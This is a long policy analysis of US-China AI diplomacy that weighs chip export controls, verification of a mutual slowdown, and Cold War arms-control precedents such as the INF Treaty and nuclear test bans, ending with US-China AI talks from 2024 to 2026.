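Rhodium Group compared two possible American policies. Under the looser one, Chinese companies would rent American chips through large American cloud providers. The ratio of American computing capacity to what Chinese companies could use would peak at seven in 2027, then fall to between three and five by 2030. Under strict enforcement, the ratio would double in 2027, from six to 12.

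Rhodium Group was mainly concerned with the size of the American advantage, but the two policies also differ in how much Washington could learn about China's computing power. An American cloud company knows how many chips each customer uses and can cut the customer off. Rented chips would therefore be the easiest part of China's computing power for Washington to measure, although allowing rentals would also give China more of it. In November, days before Trump left to meet Xi in Shenzhen, the US government closed the loophole that had let Chinese developers rent American chips in overseas data centres. If enforcement works, China will have less computing power, but if developers turn to smuggling instead, Washington will lose a source of information and gain little.

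The controls could also discredit some tools inspectors would need. Under US rules from January 2026, some chips bound for China must pass through the United States for testing. This has increased Chinese fears of tampering and back doors, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). Nvidia's hardware tracking has also caused friction. A chip that reports its location could be useful to both countries under an agreement, but Chinese officials may not trust the technology if Washington has already used it to enforce export controls.

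### When proof of compliance gives away secrets

In 2020, the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman offered a general explanation for why arms control is rare. As Gan summarises it, the transparency needed to prove a state's compliance can also threaten its security. To work, an agreement must require enough transparency to expose cheating, but not so much that honest states are better off refusing. For some weapons, no level of inspection meets both requirements.

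An inspector who confirms where a country keeps its AI chips also learns where to direct a missile strike, sabotage or a cyberattack. A full count of the chips could encourage a rival that had overestimated the country's strength. Inspecting the computations might reveal training methods or give a spy a chance to copy a model.

The two countries would have different things to hide. The United States probably has more valuable methods and models, and in Gan's example most of the follower's early progress comes from what it learns from the leader. An inspection that leaked American methods could therefore speed up the secret programme it was meant to find. China has more reason to conceal its supply of chips. An honest inventory would reveal which smuggling routes had worked, which companies had used them and where Chinese chip plants were struggling. American officials could use this information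 to design the next controls.

Washington could partly solve the second problem by promising not to punish anyone for chips that China declared by a certain date, and not to use the inventory to enforce controls. It would learn about past smuggling but give up the chance to act on it. Congress or a later administration might not honor the promise, and that risk would make Chinese companies reluctant to declare everything.

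At other steps, technology could make it easier to prove compliance without revealing secrets. Timed signals can show roughly where a chip is without revealing its exact location, and the limits on connections do not require access to code. Secure processors might eventually confirm that a chip was doing permitted work without disclosing what the work was. Automated research is again the hardest case, because the least intrusive checks cannot identify it and the best methods for protecting secrets are years away.

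Gan's model includes the resources spent on monitoring but not this loss of security. In his example, cooperation at the start of a pause is worth 1.64 to each country after subtracting those resources, compared with 1 for racing. If inspections exposed secrets and targets worth more than 0.64 to a country, it would do better to refuse the agreement. A loss of 0.3 would end the agreement after about 12 months instead of 18.9. Both countries therefore need monitoring methods that reveal less and use fewer resources.

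### Should Washington trade chips for safety?

At the US-China AI talks in Geneva in 2024, China's diplomats complained about export controls, while the American experts wanted to discuss extreme risks. Policy writers still disagree about whether Washington should offer to relax the controls.

In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace opposes any deal that would give China advanced chips in return for a commitment to stronger safety measures. He also considers a grand bargain to end the AI competition unrealistic and undesirable. He supports narrow talks about how to test models for extreme risks, and argues that China now takes those risks more seriously. For example, Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests, and an Anthropic co-founder said the lab's results resembled Anthropic's.

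The case against trading chips for safety is strongest when China offers only better safety practices. China has its own reasons to stop terrorists from misusing its models, so the United States would be loosening export controls in exchange for something China might do anyway. But a verified limit on the growth of Chinese AI would be a sacrifice for China, and it would probably expect something in return.

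McGuire reports that Chinese companies and leaders have repeatedly called export controls the biggest constraint on their AI development. If so, they would value relief highly. He still opposes offering it, because he expects China to use the chips to catch up and then break its promises. China could do that overnight, and Washington could not easily recover chips it had already sold. This is a good argument against selling chips in exchange for a signed agreement, but it is weaker against relief that Washington can withdraw, such as rented computing power.

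Sebastian Mallaby, McGuire's colleague at the Council on Foreign Relations, would consider relaxing the controls as part of a trade with China. Domino Theory, a news site, reported his view that the controls are "an act of aggression" and have not prevented China from building powerful AI. If they do little to slow China, Washington would lose little by relaxing them, but Beijing would also gain less. Mallaby's proposal works best if the controls hurt China in ways that do not much help the United States, for example by raising Chinese companies' costs without changing how soon they catch up.

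Three research assistants at Fudan University's AI governance centre come close to saying that the controls must be part of the talks. They call chips the most consequential and "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in the AI dialogue. They expect China to discuss safety and supply chains but not to accept case-by-case American approvals as a substitute for fair market access. They also expect detailed, phased negotiations, with no sudden removal of the controls. They do not speak for the Chinese government, but their position fits what its diplomats did in Geneva.

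The same article gives a reason to doubt that China would concede much in exchange for chips. Washington had approved sales of up to 75,000 H200 chips to each of about ten Chinese companies, but Nvidia had delivered none by late May. The Fudan writers thought China unlikely to build its most important computing centres on foreign supplies that it considered insecure. Chinese chips had 41% of their home market in 2025. This is consistent with McGuire's 2%, because Chinese firms can have a large share of a market that is short of foreign chips and still produce far less computing power than American firms. But the 41% share does mean that access to American chips will probably be worth less to Beijing each year.

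### Threatening to throttle China

Simon Goldstein and Salib expect China to refuse permanent second place, so they want the United States to offer a mutual deal and be prepared to threaten "throttling" to encourage China to accept it. Chips and rented computing power are the most obvious things for Washington to throttle.

A threat like this can work only if China expects to suffer if it refuses and to be spared if it complies. An example with invented payoffs for China shows how much each expectation matters:

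| Outcome | Value to China |
|---|---|
| Refuses, and the US does not throttle | 50 |
| Refuses, and the US throttles | 30 |
| Accepts permanent second place | 25 |
| Accepts a mutual deal, and the US keeps its word | 55 |
| Accepts a mutual deal, and the US throttles anyway | 20 |

With these numbers, the threat of throttling would not make China accept permanent second place, because China would rather be throttled. Whether it accepts the mutual deal depends on how likely it thinks Washington is to throttle after a refusal (c) and to keep its word after an acceptance (r). Refusing is worth 50 − 20c and accepting is worth 20 + 35r, so China accepts if 35r + 20c is greater than 30.

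For Chinese leaders to accept a deal, r has to be above 0.86 if they think the threat is empty, but only above 0.29 if they are certain it is real. A credible threat therefore reduces the trust a deal requires, but some trust is still necessary. If Chinese leaders believe the United States will throttle them whatever they do, they compare 20 with 30 and refuse.

This supports Goldstein and Salib's view that Washington should offer a mutual deal, not just apply more pressure. It also exposes a difficulty, because the United States already restricts chip sales and can threaten only measures it hasn't yet taken. Each new control leaves it with fewer of those.

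Rhodium Group's scenarios give some idea of how much more pressure America could apply. Its strict scenario includes stopping smuggling, controlling remote access and withdrawing permission to sell H200 chips. That would roughly halve China's computing power relative to America's in 2027, so the threat would be serious. The effect in 2030 depends on Chinese chip production. If production grows slowly, American capacity is 17 times China's under strict controls and five times under looser ones. If production grows quickly, the figures are five and three. Assuming American capacity is the same under both policies, strict controls would reduce China's computing power by about 70% in the first case and 40% in the second. The threat could therefore lose much of its force within a few years.

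It may also be hard to believe. Rhodium Group thinks Washington will probably follow a confused middle course, partly because American officials fear Chinese retaliation. In the example, if China puts the chance of throttling at 50%, r must be above 0.57, which is a lot of trust to expect between these two governments.

A "mutual" pause is also hard to define. If both countries stopped where they are, China would remain behind for as long as the pause lasted, and its leaders might see a long pause as the permanent second place that Goldstein and Salib expect them to reject. A common ceiling, which China could reach before it had to stop, would avoid this. But the United States would then lose the lead that gives it time to respond to cheating, so it would need much better verification.

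A country that accepts a deal under threat has more reason to cheat than one that wants the limits for its own safety. If Beijing expected throttling, it might stockpile chips before signing and hide some of them, which would make the first inventory less reliable. Washington would therefore do better to announce the offer and the threat together than to spend a year threatening first.

### Designs that separate talks from controls

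The most modest design keeps export controls out of the talks. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes regular meetings at which technical experts exchange research on cyberattacks, dangerous weapons and AI failures. Each country would adopt the measures it considered useful for its own reasons, without trading concessions, as both did in 2024 when they affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The US would not use the talks to restrict China's open-weight models, and any negotiations about export controls would take place elsewhere.

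China could still send officials who want to discuss chips. MacCarthy and Schonander recommend that Washington send officials of the same political rank, but also technical experts. Singer says neither country should explain how it tries to extract sensitive data from models, or share specialised knowledge, in fields such as biology, that could make misuse easier.

This design can run alongside almost any chip policy because neither country has to concede anything. But talks without concessions are unlikely to produce a slowdown by themselves. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026) noted that the two governments agreed in September to hold further AI talks and set up a channel for incidents, but neither agreed to slow down. Talks could still prepare for a slowdown if the experts also tested verification methods. For example, American and Chinese engineers could try to break the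 same tamper-evident seal, or test whether a group of chips with limited connections could join a training run. They could use old chips and published models, so neither country would have to reveal secrets or relax export controls.

A more ambitious design would ease the controls only after inspectors had confirmed particular steps. Washington could begin with the forms of relief that are easiest to reverse. One possible schedule is:

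| What inspectors confirm | What Washington does | What happens if China stops complying |
|---|---|---|
| China's chip register matches a random sample | It does not punish the use of declared smuggled chips | Enforcement resumes against undeclared chips |
| Cameras and regular inspections are working | It lets Chinese companies rent more American computing power in monitored data centres | American providers cut off access |
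| China has kept an agreed limit for a year | It sells some chips with licences that expire | The licences lapse |

Controls on chip-making equipment would stay in place longest, because Washington could not take back the knowledge and production that the equipment made possible. The schedule partly addresses McGuire's objection, since China would receive little that it could keep after breaking the agreement. Small steps also give China less reason to pretend to cooperate if it is seeking dominance.

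The later steps would be risky even with good inspections. If China cheated, the extra computing power would help it catch up faster, so Washington would have to cap the total and keep the additional chips where inspectors could watch them. The last step also depends on licences that a state could not defeat, and Scher and Thiergart do not expect these to be possible on existing chips without cameras or seals. Beijing might reject the arrangement as another form of the conditional approval that the Fudan writers criticise. It would be more likely to accept if American companies faced the same inspections and limits.

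The third design freezes the controls at their present level and tightens them only if China breaks the agreement. China would receive no new technology, so Americans who oppose trading chips for safety should find this design easier to accept. Beijing would gain protection from further controls, which is useful if it expects them to keep tightening. This design is also the best suited to the threat that Goldstein and Salib recommend, because Washington would still have tighter controls left to impose.

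Washington would first have to define which export controls it was freezing. It would need to keep pursuing smugglers, since new undeclared chips would make the register useless, but Beijing might call any new enforcement a tightening. The agreement could let each government enforce listed rules but forbid additions to the list. Congress would also have to cooperate, because new controls passed for unrelated reasons would punish China for a breach it had not committed.

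The two governments would also need a procedure for suspected breaches, since inspectors and intelligence agencies will sometimes be wrong. A country that found unexplained chip use could demand records and a challenge inspection within a few days. If the other country refused, or could not explain the chip use, the first could suspend some chip licences or access to rented computing while the inquiry continued. It would restore them if the inspectors found an innocent explanation.

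Export controls could continue after an agreement. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China jointly lead a coalition whose members use controls on chips and chip-making equipment to stop other countries from building dangerous AI outside the agreement. American officials would have to be confident that China was complying before they treated it as a partner in enforcing controls they had designed to hold it back.

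## Has arming while offering restraint worked before?

No government has tried any of these designs on AI, but the United States and the Soviet Union tried similar combinations with nuclear weapons. Several ended in agreement, though historians still argue over whether the pressure, the offer or a change of leaders led to those agreements.

### The missiles NATO offered to give up

In the mid-1970s, the Soviet Union began replacing its old missiles aimed at Western Europe with the SS-20, a mobile missile that carried three warheads and could hit most Western European capitals from deep inside Soviet territory. NATO responded in December 1979 with a plan to station 572 American missiles in five European countries (108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 cruise missiles) while seeking an agreement to limit such missiles on both sides. NATO called these "two parallel and complementary approaches"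 in its communiqué, reproduced in German History in Documents and Images. It was willing to "halt, modify or reverse" the deployment in return for a concrete agreement, according to the European Leadership Network's *The Demise of the INF Treaty* (2019).

This is the closest precedent for a hedged strategy, with one important difference: NATO offered to give up the source of its pressure, which most of the AI proposals do not.

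The missiles would take about four years to build and install, which left time to negotiate first. Talks began in November 1981. President Reagan opened with the "zero option", under which the United States would cancel its missiles if the Soviet Union dismantled its own. *The Treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces* (Bohlen, Burns and colleagues, 2012) describes two years of talks that achieved very little. The boldest attempt came in 1982, when the American negotiator, Paul Nitze, took his Soviet counterpart for a walk in the woods and suggested that each side keep 75 launchers in Europe. The United States would have had 300 warheads to the Soviet Union's 225, but all the American warheads would have been on slow cruise missiles, with no Pershing IIs. The proposal met opposition in Washington and got no support in Moscow.

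Soviet leaders apparently hoped that protesters in Western Europe would stop the deployment for them. In November 1983, as the first Pershing IIs reached West Germany, the Soviet delegation walked out. It also broke off the talks on long-range weapons.

By the end of 1984, Moscow was quietly signalling that it wanted to return to the talks. They resumed in March 1985, the month Mikhail Gorbachev took power. Over the next two years, he dropped the Soviet demand for compensation for British and French nuclear weapons, separated the missile talks from a dispute over American missile defences, and agreed to give up the missiles in Asia as well as those in Europe. In December 1987, he and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991, the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles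 and the United States 846. Inspectors visited bases and kept a permanent watch on one missile factory in each country.

### Pershing or Gorbachev?

Bohlen and colleagues find it hard to believe that the talks would have ended as they did without the American missiles. Gorbachev's own account supports them. He told Lifflander (2012), in *Q&A*, that the Soviet deployment had been a mistake because it let the Americans put Pershing IIs within five minutes' flight of Moscow, which was "like holding a gun to our head". (American officials insisted that the missile could not reach Moscow. Soviet leaders never believed them.)

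Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, put more weight on changes inside the Soviet Union. Soviet war planners had realised in the 1970s that a nuclear war in Europe would wipe out their advantage in conventional forces, although Party doctrine kept them from admitting it. Gorbachev came to office believing that the arms race was dangerous and ruining the economy. Savranskaya and Blanton also quote Anatoly Dobrynin, the longtime Soviet ambassador in Washington, who wrote that Reagan's belligerence "backfired". Before Gorbachev, it had led Soviet leaders to dig in for a long confrontation.

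The timing counts against both simple explanations. The Soviet leaders who faced the new missiles in 1984 agreed to return to the talks but kept their main demands, so the deployment did not win the concessions by itself. Gorbachev did make concessions, but he most wanted the Pershing IIs removed in return, and he could not have bargained for that if NATO had never installed them. He might have cut the SS-20s anyway to save money, and in 1988 he did announce large cuts in conventional forces without asking for anything in return. But without the Pershing IIs to bargain over, he would have had much less reason to eliminate the SS-20s entirely.

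The deployment therefore gave Gorbachev a reason to trade, and he could accept the terms NATO had been offering for more than five years when he took power. A standing offer can be worth making even if the current government will refuse it, because the next government may accept it.

In *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, Wittner credits a third cause, public protest. Huge demonstrations frightened European governments, which pressed Washington to negotiate seriously. Some American officials had backed the zero option because they expected Moscow to reject it, and Defence Secretary Caspar Weinberger was reluctant to propose it in case Moscow said yes. When Gorbachev accepted, Washington could not easily back out. Secretary of State George Shultz recalled that reversing the American position would have been "political dynamite". Protest better explains why the American offer survived than why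 the Soviets made concessions, since most of those came after the European movements had lost momentum. But the American experience is encouraging for anyone who doubts that a government would honour a public offer, because this one bound even officials who had never wanted Moscow to accept it.

According to the National Security Archive's *Thirtieth Anniversary of NATO's Dual-Track Decision*, NATO's decision also worsened relations with Moscow, where some officials felt it left them nothing to lose by invading Afghanistan. Soviet troops invaded later that month.

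### Pausing nuclear tests, 1958 to 1963

Test bans are closer to what a pause in AI development would involve, because they limit new weapons and leave existing ones alone. In March 1958, just after finishing a series of tests, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing. The United States and Britain completed their own tests that year, and by early November all three had stopped. They then negotiated in Geneva over a permanent ban and disagreed mainly about inspections, while no agreement bound them to keep the pause. At the end of 1959, President Eisenhower said the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice first. France, which had never joined the moratorium, exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

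On September 1, 1961, the Soviet Union began a series of more than 50 tests in just over two months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. Tests on that scale need months of preparation, so the work must have begun during the moratorium. The United States resumed underground testing within about two weeks, but it was not ready to test in the atmosphere and took nearly eight months to do so, partly because its test organisation had run down during the pause. The Soviet preparations were much like the secret advance that AI strategists worry about.

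President Kennedy tried again on June 10, 1963. In a speech at American University, he announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not, and that talks on a test ban would soon open in Moscow. This was a true standing offer, and each side could check from a distance whether the other complied. Meanwhile, the United States kept building long-range missiles, in which it was already far ahead. Eight weeks later, American, British and Soviet ministers signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground.

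They left out underground tests because they could not agree on how to tell them from earthquakes. The United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, and Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had offered two or three. Kennedy also prepared for cheating. To win the support of his military chiefs, he promised to continue underground tests, maintain the weapons laboratories and improve detection. He also promised to stay ready to resume atmospheric tests quickly, which addressed the problem of 1961.

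### Osgood's method

Kennedy's approach resembled a plan that the psychologist Charles Osgood had published in 1962 in *An Alternative to War or Surrender*. Osgood called it graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT. One side announces that it wants to reduce tension, then takes a small conciliatory step on the date it promised, in a way its rival can check. It invites the rival to do something similar but does not wait for a reply, and it keeps taking small steps for a while even if none comes. The next step can be larger if the rival responds well, and if the rival takes advantage, the first side retaliates just enough to restore the balance. Unlike a tit-for-tat player, it does not stop cooperating after one bad move. It keeps the weapons it needs for defence throughout.

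In his 1967 article *The Kennedy Experiment*, the sociologist Amitai Etzioni treated the months after the speech as a partial test of Osgood's theory. The Soviet government stopped jamming Voice of America broadcasts. Khrushchev welcomed the speech and said he would stop producing strategic bombers. The two governments agreed on a hotline, and by October Kennedy had approved wheat sales to the Soviet Union. Tension fell, as the theory predicted.

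But most of these steps required little sacrifice, as Etzioni recognised. The United States had recently completed a large round of tests and did not urgently need another, and bombers were already giving way to missiles. The exchange slowed in the autumn and stopped after Kennedy's assassination in November, so nobody found out whether small steps would have led to larger sacrifices. The Cuban missile crisis had also nearly brought the two countries to war eight months before the speech, which might have made their leaders more careful even without Osgood's approach.

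Laboratory experiments can separate the method's effects from such coincidences. Svenn Lindskold, a psychologist at Ohio University, reviewed them in 1978 and found strong support for Osgood's main steps. Announcing an intention to cooperate made cooperation more likely, repeated conciliatory acts built trust, and keeping power equal protected the conciliatory player from exploitation.

In a typical design, *Conciliation with Simultaneous or Sequential Interaction* (Lindskold, 1979) had 96 people play against a simulated opponent. The opponent cooperated half the time in the first ten rounds and all the time in the last ten. In between, it either carried on as before or announced and followed a conciliatory strategy that included some retaliation. Some participants moved before the opponent, some after and some at the same time, which varied how exposed each side was.

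A related experiment tested how to word an offer. After ten rounds, some players received a handwritten note that amounted to "If you cooperate, I will". Others received a note in which the opponent promised unconditionally to cooperate, because that was how both could earn the most. A third group received no note. Both notes increased cooperation, but the unconditional promise increased it more. The difference was clearest in the last rounds, when the opponent always cooperated and was easiest to exploit.

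This counts against conditional restraint, which relies on the first kind of message. But the players risked only points, whereas a government that made an unconditional promise about AI could lose its lead. A reasonable compromise is to take a small step unconditionally and keep the large ones conditional, as Osgood proposed.

Being tough beforehand seems to matter less. In another experiment, an opponent first retaliated against the players' attacks and later made honest promises to cooperate. Players cooperated more at first if the retaliation had been equal to their own attack than if it had been unequal, but the difference soon faded. An opponent that had not retaliated did not do significantly worse.

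### A Soviet pause that Washington did not match

Gorbachev's nuclear test moratorium followed Osgood's method more closely than Kennedy's speech had, but the United States did not respond in kind. The moratorium began on August 6, 1985, and the United States carried out more than 20 tests over the next 19 months. Gorbachev extended the moratorium several times, but the Soviet Union ended it after an American test in February 1987.

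*Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026) gives several reasons why the United States refused to join Gorbachev's pause in nuclear testing. Many officials remembered 1961 and were determined "never to be taken in again". The Soviet Union seemed to have rushed through an unusually large number of tests just before the pause, and Reagan told reporters that a mutual halt would leave the United States unable to catch up. The United States was also building a new generation of nuclear weapons. Some officials suspected that Gorbachev wanted to hold back their missile defence programme, and a later Soviet document suggests they were at least partly right. Gorbachev also wrote to Reagan privately about the pause but announced it publicly the next day, which looked like propaganda.

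A country that has just finished its tests gives up little by pausing, so the Americans had reason to discount the announcement. The extensions were better evidence of Soviet sincerity, because the Soviet Union gave up more with each one while American tests continued. Bidgood and Revill cite the scholar Alan Collins, who argues that this persistence began to reduce Western distrust.

Reagan had responded by inviting Soviet experts to measure an American test in Nevada. Soviet media dismissed the invitation as a distraction, but experts from the two countries began meeting in July 1986, and in 1988 they ran a joint experiment in measuring tests. Two treaties from the 1970s that limited the size of explosions came into force in 1990. The work on verification outlasted the moratorium, which supports the case for starting such work before anyone has agreed to slow down.

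### The cuts of autumn 1991

On September 27, 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced on television that the United States would destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use on the battlefield or at sea, from its surface ships and attack submarines. He asked the Soviet Union to take similar steps, but most of the American cuts did not depend on its answer. A small group had drawn up the measures in three weeks, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *25 Years Ago Today a President Changed Nuclear Policy Forever*. Gorbachev replied eight days later with a similar list and some additions. The American nuclear stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, according to Koch's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*.

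Bush handled the announcement more carefully than Gorbachev had in 1985. An American diplomat briefed Gorbachev that morning, and Bush telephoned him before going on television. The circumstances were also much easier, since relations were good and both countries had largely finished modernising their nuclear forces. Bush was worried about who would control Soviet warheads after the failed coup in August, and both governments wanted to save money. An internal Soviet estimate put the savings from Gorbachev's cuts at about 11 billion roubles.

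The United States put little deliberate pressure on Moscow, though Soviet leaders could see how weak their country had become. The episode is good evidence that two governments can cut weapons quickly without a treaty when both want to be rid of them, but it is much weaker evidence about a rival that wants to keep them.

The pledges were not legally binding and did not provide for inspections or data exchanges. *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*, by Sokov and Potter, describes this as giving up durability for speed. Moscow had proposed a binding, verifiable treaty on tactical weapons, but Washington was not prepared to negotiate one, and the Soviet Union soon fell apart. American officials later accused Russia of keeping some weapons it had promised to give up, and the two countries had no agreed way to settle the dispute. There is still no treaty limiting these weapons.

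### Do great powers answer in kind?

Famous cases can mislead because people remember the offers that led to treaties. Goldstein and Freeman, in *Three-Way Street* (1990), instead studied four decades of relations among the United States, the Soviet Union and China. Using records of public events scored by how cooperative or hostile each was, they tested whether a change in one country's behaviour predicted a change in another's. They found enough reciprocity to support a strategy of cooperative initiatives. A reanalysis published the next year described the behaviour of all three countries as a fairly stable mix of reciprocity and bureaucratic routine, with complicated and lopsided links among them.

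If routine explains much of what governments do, a single gesture may have little effect, and an initiative has to last long enough to disrupt old habits. This fits Goldstein and Freeman's conclusion that the 1985 moratorium improved the Soviet Union's image among the American public, American allies and a few members of Reagan's administration, but did not stop American tests. However, their data cover only what governments did and said in public, so the data are weak evidence about how a country responds when its rival might be hiding a weapons programme.

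### What carries over to AI

Bidgood and Revill also studied America's renunciation of biological weapons in 1969. They suggest that unilateral restraint works better once weapons development has levelled off, and that rivals are more likely to reciprocate when both sides are at similar stages of modernisation. They acknowledge that three cases cannot establish a rule. If the pattern holds, AI is a poor candidate for unilateral restraint at present, because its development is still speeding up. Waiting for it to level off would not address fears about what could happen before then.

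AI also leaves less time for a rival to change its mind. NATO could keep its offer open for years because its military position did not depend on a lead of a few months. The American lead in AI may not last until China has a leader who wants a deal. But diplomacy can be quick if governments have done the groundwork, as the test ban and the 1991 cuts showed. Negotiators had argued over test bans for years before Kennedy's speech, and Bush's measures used ideas Gorbachev had proposed years earlier, according to the National Security Archive (2016).

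Fear of accidents with a country's own technology played little part in the INF talks, but a similar fear contributed to the test ban. Fallout from a country's nuclear tests could harm its own people, and public alarm about this gave governments a reason to stop testing that did not depend on trusting their rivals. AI accidents could give both governments a similar reason for restraint if both saw such accidents as a danger at home.

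Kennedy could order a halt to American nuclear tests because the government owned the bombs. Private companies own the leading American AI models, so the government would need legislation or the companies' consent to promise a halt. Anthropic's delay of its next model is a small first step of the kind Osgood recommended, but it commits only one company.

Nuclear cuts could also save money, since missiles have no civilian use. But slowing AI would cost a great deal, because companies sell civilian customers the same chips and models that worry defence planners. This is a reason to limit a few dangerous kinds of research rather than slow AI as a whole.

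Inspectors could count chips much as they counted missiles, but automated AI research, like underground nuclear testing, is harder to monitor. After a 1963 treaty banned atmospheric tests, the Americans and the Soviets each exploded more bombs underground than they had in the atmosphere. A limit on large training runs could similarly lead companies to shift effort into research that inspectors cannot see.

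The most important difference may be which side is behind. In 1979, NATO responded to a Soviet advantage in one class of missile, and both sides could later give up that class because they kept enough long-range weapons to deter an attack. Under most AI proposals, the country in front would ask the country behind to stop. The best guide to China's response may be Reagan's in 1985, when he refused a pause that he thought would leave the United States behind. The Soviet Union accepted a test ban in 1963 while it was behind in long-range missiles, but the ban allowed it to keep building them. This is another reason to expect China to prefer a common ceiling to a freeze.

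China may also draw its own lessons from the Cold War. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who now runs the AI Policy Network, met Communist Party advisers, AI lab directors and security strategists in China before the May 2026 summit. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, he recalls telling one of them that Washington and Moscow took more than a decade after the Cuban missile crisis to build towards nuclear coordination. The person replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

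One unnamed person's remark does not establish Chinese policy, and the people Beall met also asked to shift the conversation from competition to managing risk. Beall himself wants the United States to tighten export controls and compete without restraint, cooperating with China only on weaponised and runaway AI. He argues that the 2024 Geneva talks produced nothing because Washington lacked leverage, and that it has leverage now.

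The remark is doubtful as history. A failing economy and national independence movements did far more to break up the Soviet Union than arms control, which helped it spend less on weapons. But Beijing could easily see the INF Treaty as a warning. The Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States under what Savranskaya and Blanton call a "hugely unequal agreement", and it broke up four years after signing it. When Americans cite the treaty as proof that pressure works, they may strengthen the Chinese suspicion that agreements are for countries that are losing.

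The test ban would be a better precedent to raise with Chinese officials, because the Soviet Union was well behind when it signed and had at least as many intercontinental missiles as the United States by about 1970. For the same reason, the precedent will appeal less to Americans who want their lead in AI to last.

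## What has happened since Washington began doing both with China?

Washington was already restricting China's access to AI chips when it first agreed to discuss AI with Beijing. In October 2023, the Biden administration tightened the export controls it had introduced a year earlier. A month later, President Biden and Xi Jinping met in California and agreed to government talks on the risks of advanced AI. Washington has applied pressure alongside every official exchange since then, and Beijing has often done the same.

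### One round of talks, 2024

The delegations met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, which came to discuss technical risks. Yang Tao, head of the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. His delegation objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry and said the United Nations should be the main forum for governing AI. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI. On the same day, Biden announced that the US tariff on Chinese semiconductors would double to 50%.

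The two governments published separate accounts of the meeting and never held a second round under Biden. Commentators disagree about why. Beall, the former Pentagon official, blames a lack of American leverage. But the delegations had also come to discuss different subjects, and an American presidential election was less than six months away. One meeting is too little evidence to choose between these explanations.

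In July, China suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control and non-proliferation, which had begun only the previous November. The Foreign Ministry blamed American arms sales to Taiwan, so this was not a reply to the chip controls. But the suspension showed that Beijing was willing to halt talks about one danger to protest about something else, and it could do the same with AI.

When Biden and Xi met in Lima on November 16, they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. American policy had required human control since 2022, so only China's affirmation was new. The statement included no way to verify compliance and did not require either government to change any practice it had acknowledged.

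Sixteen days later, the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to move data quickly, and added 140 companies and other organisations to its blacklist. The next day, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips and military equipment.

### Controls, rare earths and a truce, 2025

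After Donald Trump returned to office, American chip policy changed direction several times. In April 2025, his administration began requiring a licence to sell China the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls. In May, it withdrew a Biden rule that would have limited AI chip exports to most of the world. In July, it agreed to let H20 sales resume, and it later arranged to take 15% of the revenue.

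By then, China was less eager to buy. At the end of July, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws in the H20, and officials later discouraged Chinese companies from using it. Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors.

The most serious exchange of pressure began on September 29, only ten days after Trump and Xi had spoken by telephone. The Commerce Department extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it. This closed an easy way around the controls but also blacklisted thousands of subsidiaries.

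China answered on October 9 with new controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in motors, missiles and chip-making machines. China refines about 90% of the world's supply. Under the new rules, even foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to export certain products if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value. Officials would decide case by case whether to approve exports for use in advanced chips and in AI with military potential. Washington had long used similar rules to control foreign-made goods that depended on American technology.

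Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. On October 30, he and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed on a truce. The United States suspended the rule on subsidiaries for a year, and China suspended its October controls for the same period.

The American account made the deal sound more lasting than the Chinese account did. The White House said in its *Fact Sheet* (2025) that China had committed to "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed controls on rare earths and to end its retaliation against American chip companies. China's Commerce Ministry said only that it would suspend the October measures, which left China free to restore them.

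The truce showed that Washington would hold back a technology control if China offered something valuable enough in return, in this case relief from a threat China had made three weeks earlier. The truce did not limit AI development or mention safety testing.

### Chips that China could buy but mostly did not

In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, if the US government received 25% of the revenue. New licensing rules followed in January. By the time of the Beijing summit in May 2026, Washington had approved large sales, but Nvidia had not delivered any chips.

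Six months later, orders were still scarce. On November 20, Treasury Secretary Bessent told CNBC that the H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy under licence and that he had seen "a paucity of orders", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story. He attributed this to China's effort to build its own chips, which he thought was probably many years behind.

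Demand was low, but Bessent's explanation for it is an inference. Chinese companies may have wanted more chips than their government would let them buy. Beijing might also have expected Washington to change its policy again, as it had with the H20. Either way, the H200 approvals are poor evidence about whether relief from export controls can persuade China to show restraint, because Washington asked only for a share of the revenue in return.

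### The Beijing summit, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15. The two governments agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, South China Morning Post). Bessent said at the time that the United States could hold such talks because it was ahead. This is close to the argument for negotiating from a lead, but he did not say what the United States would give up.

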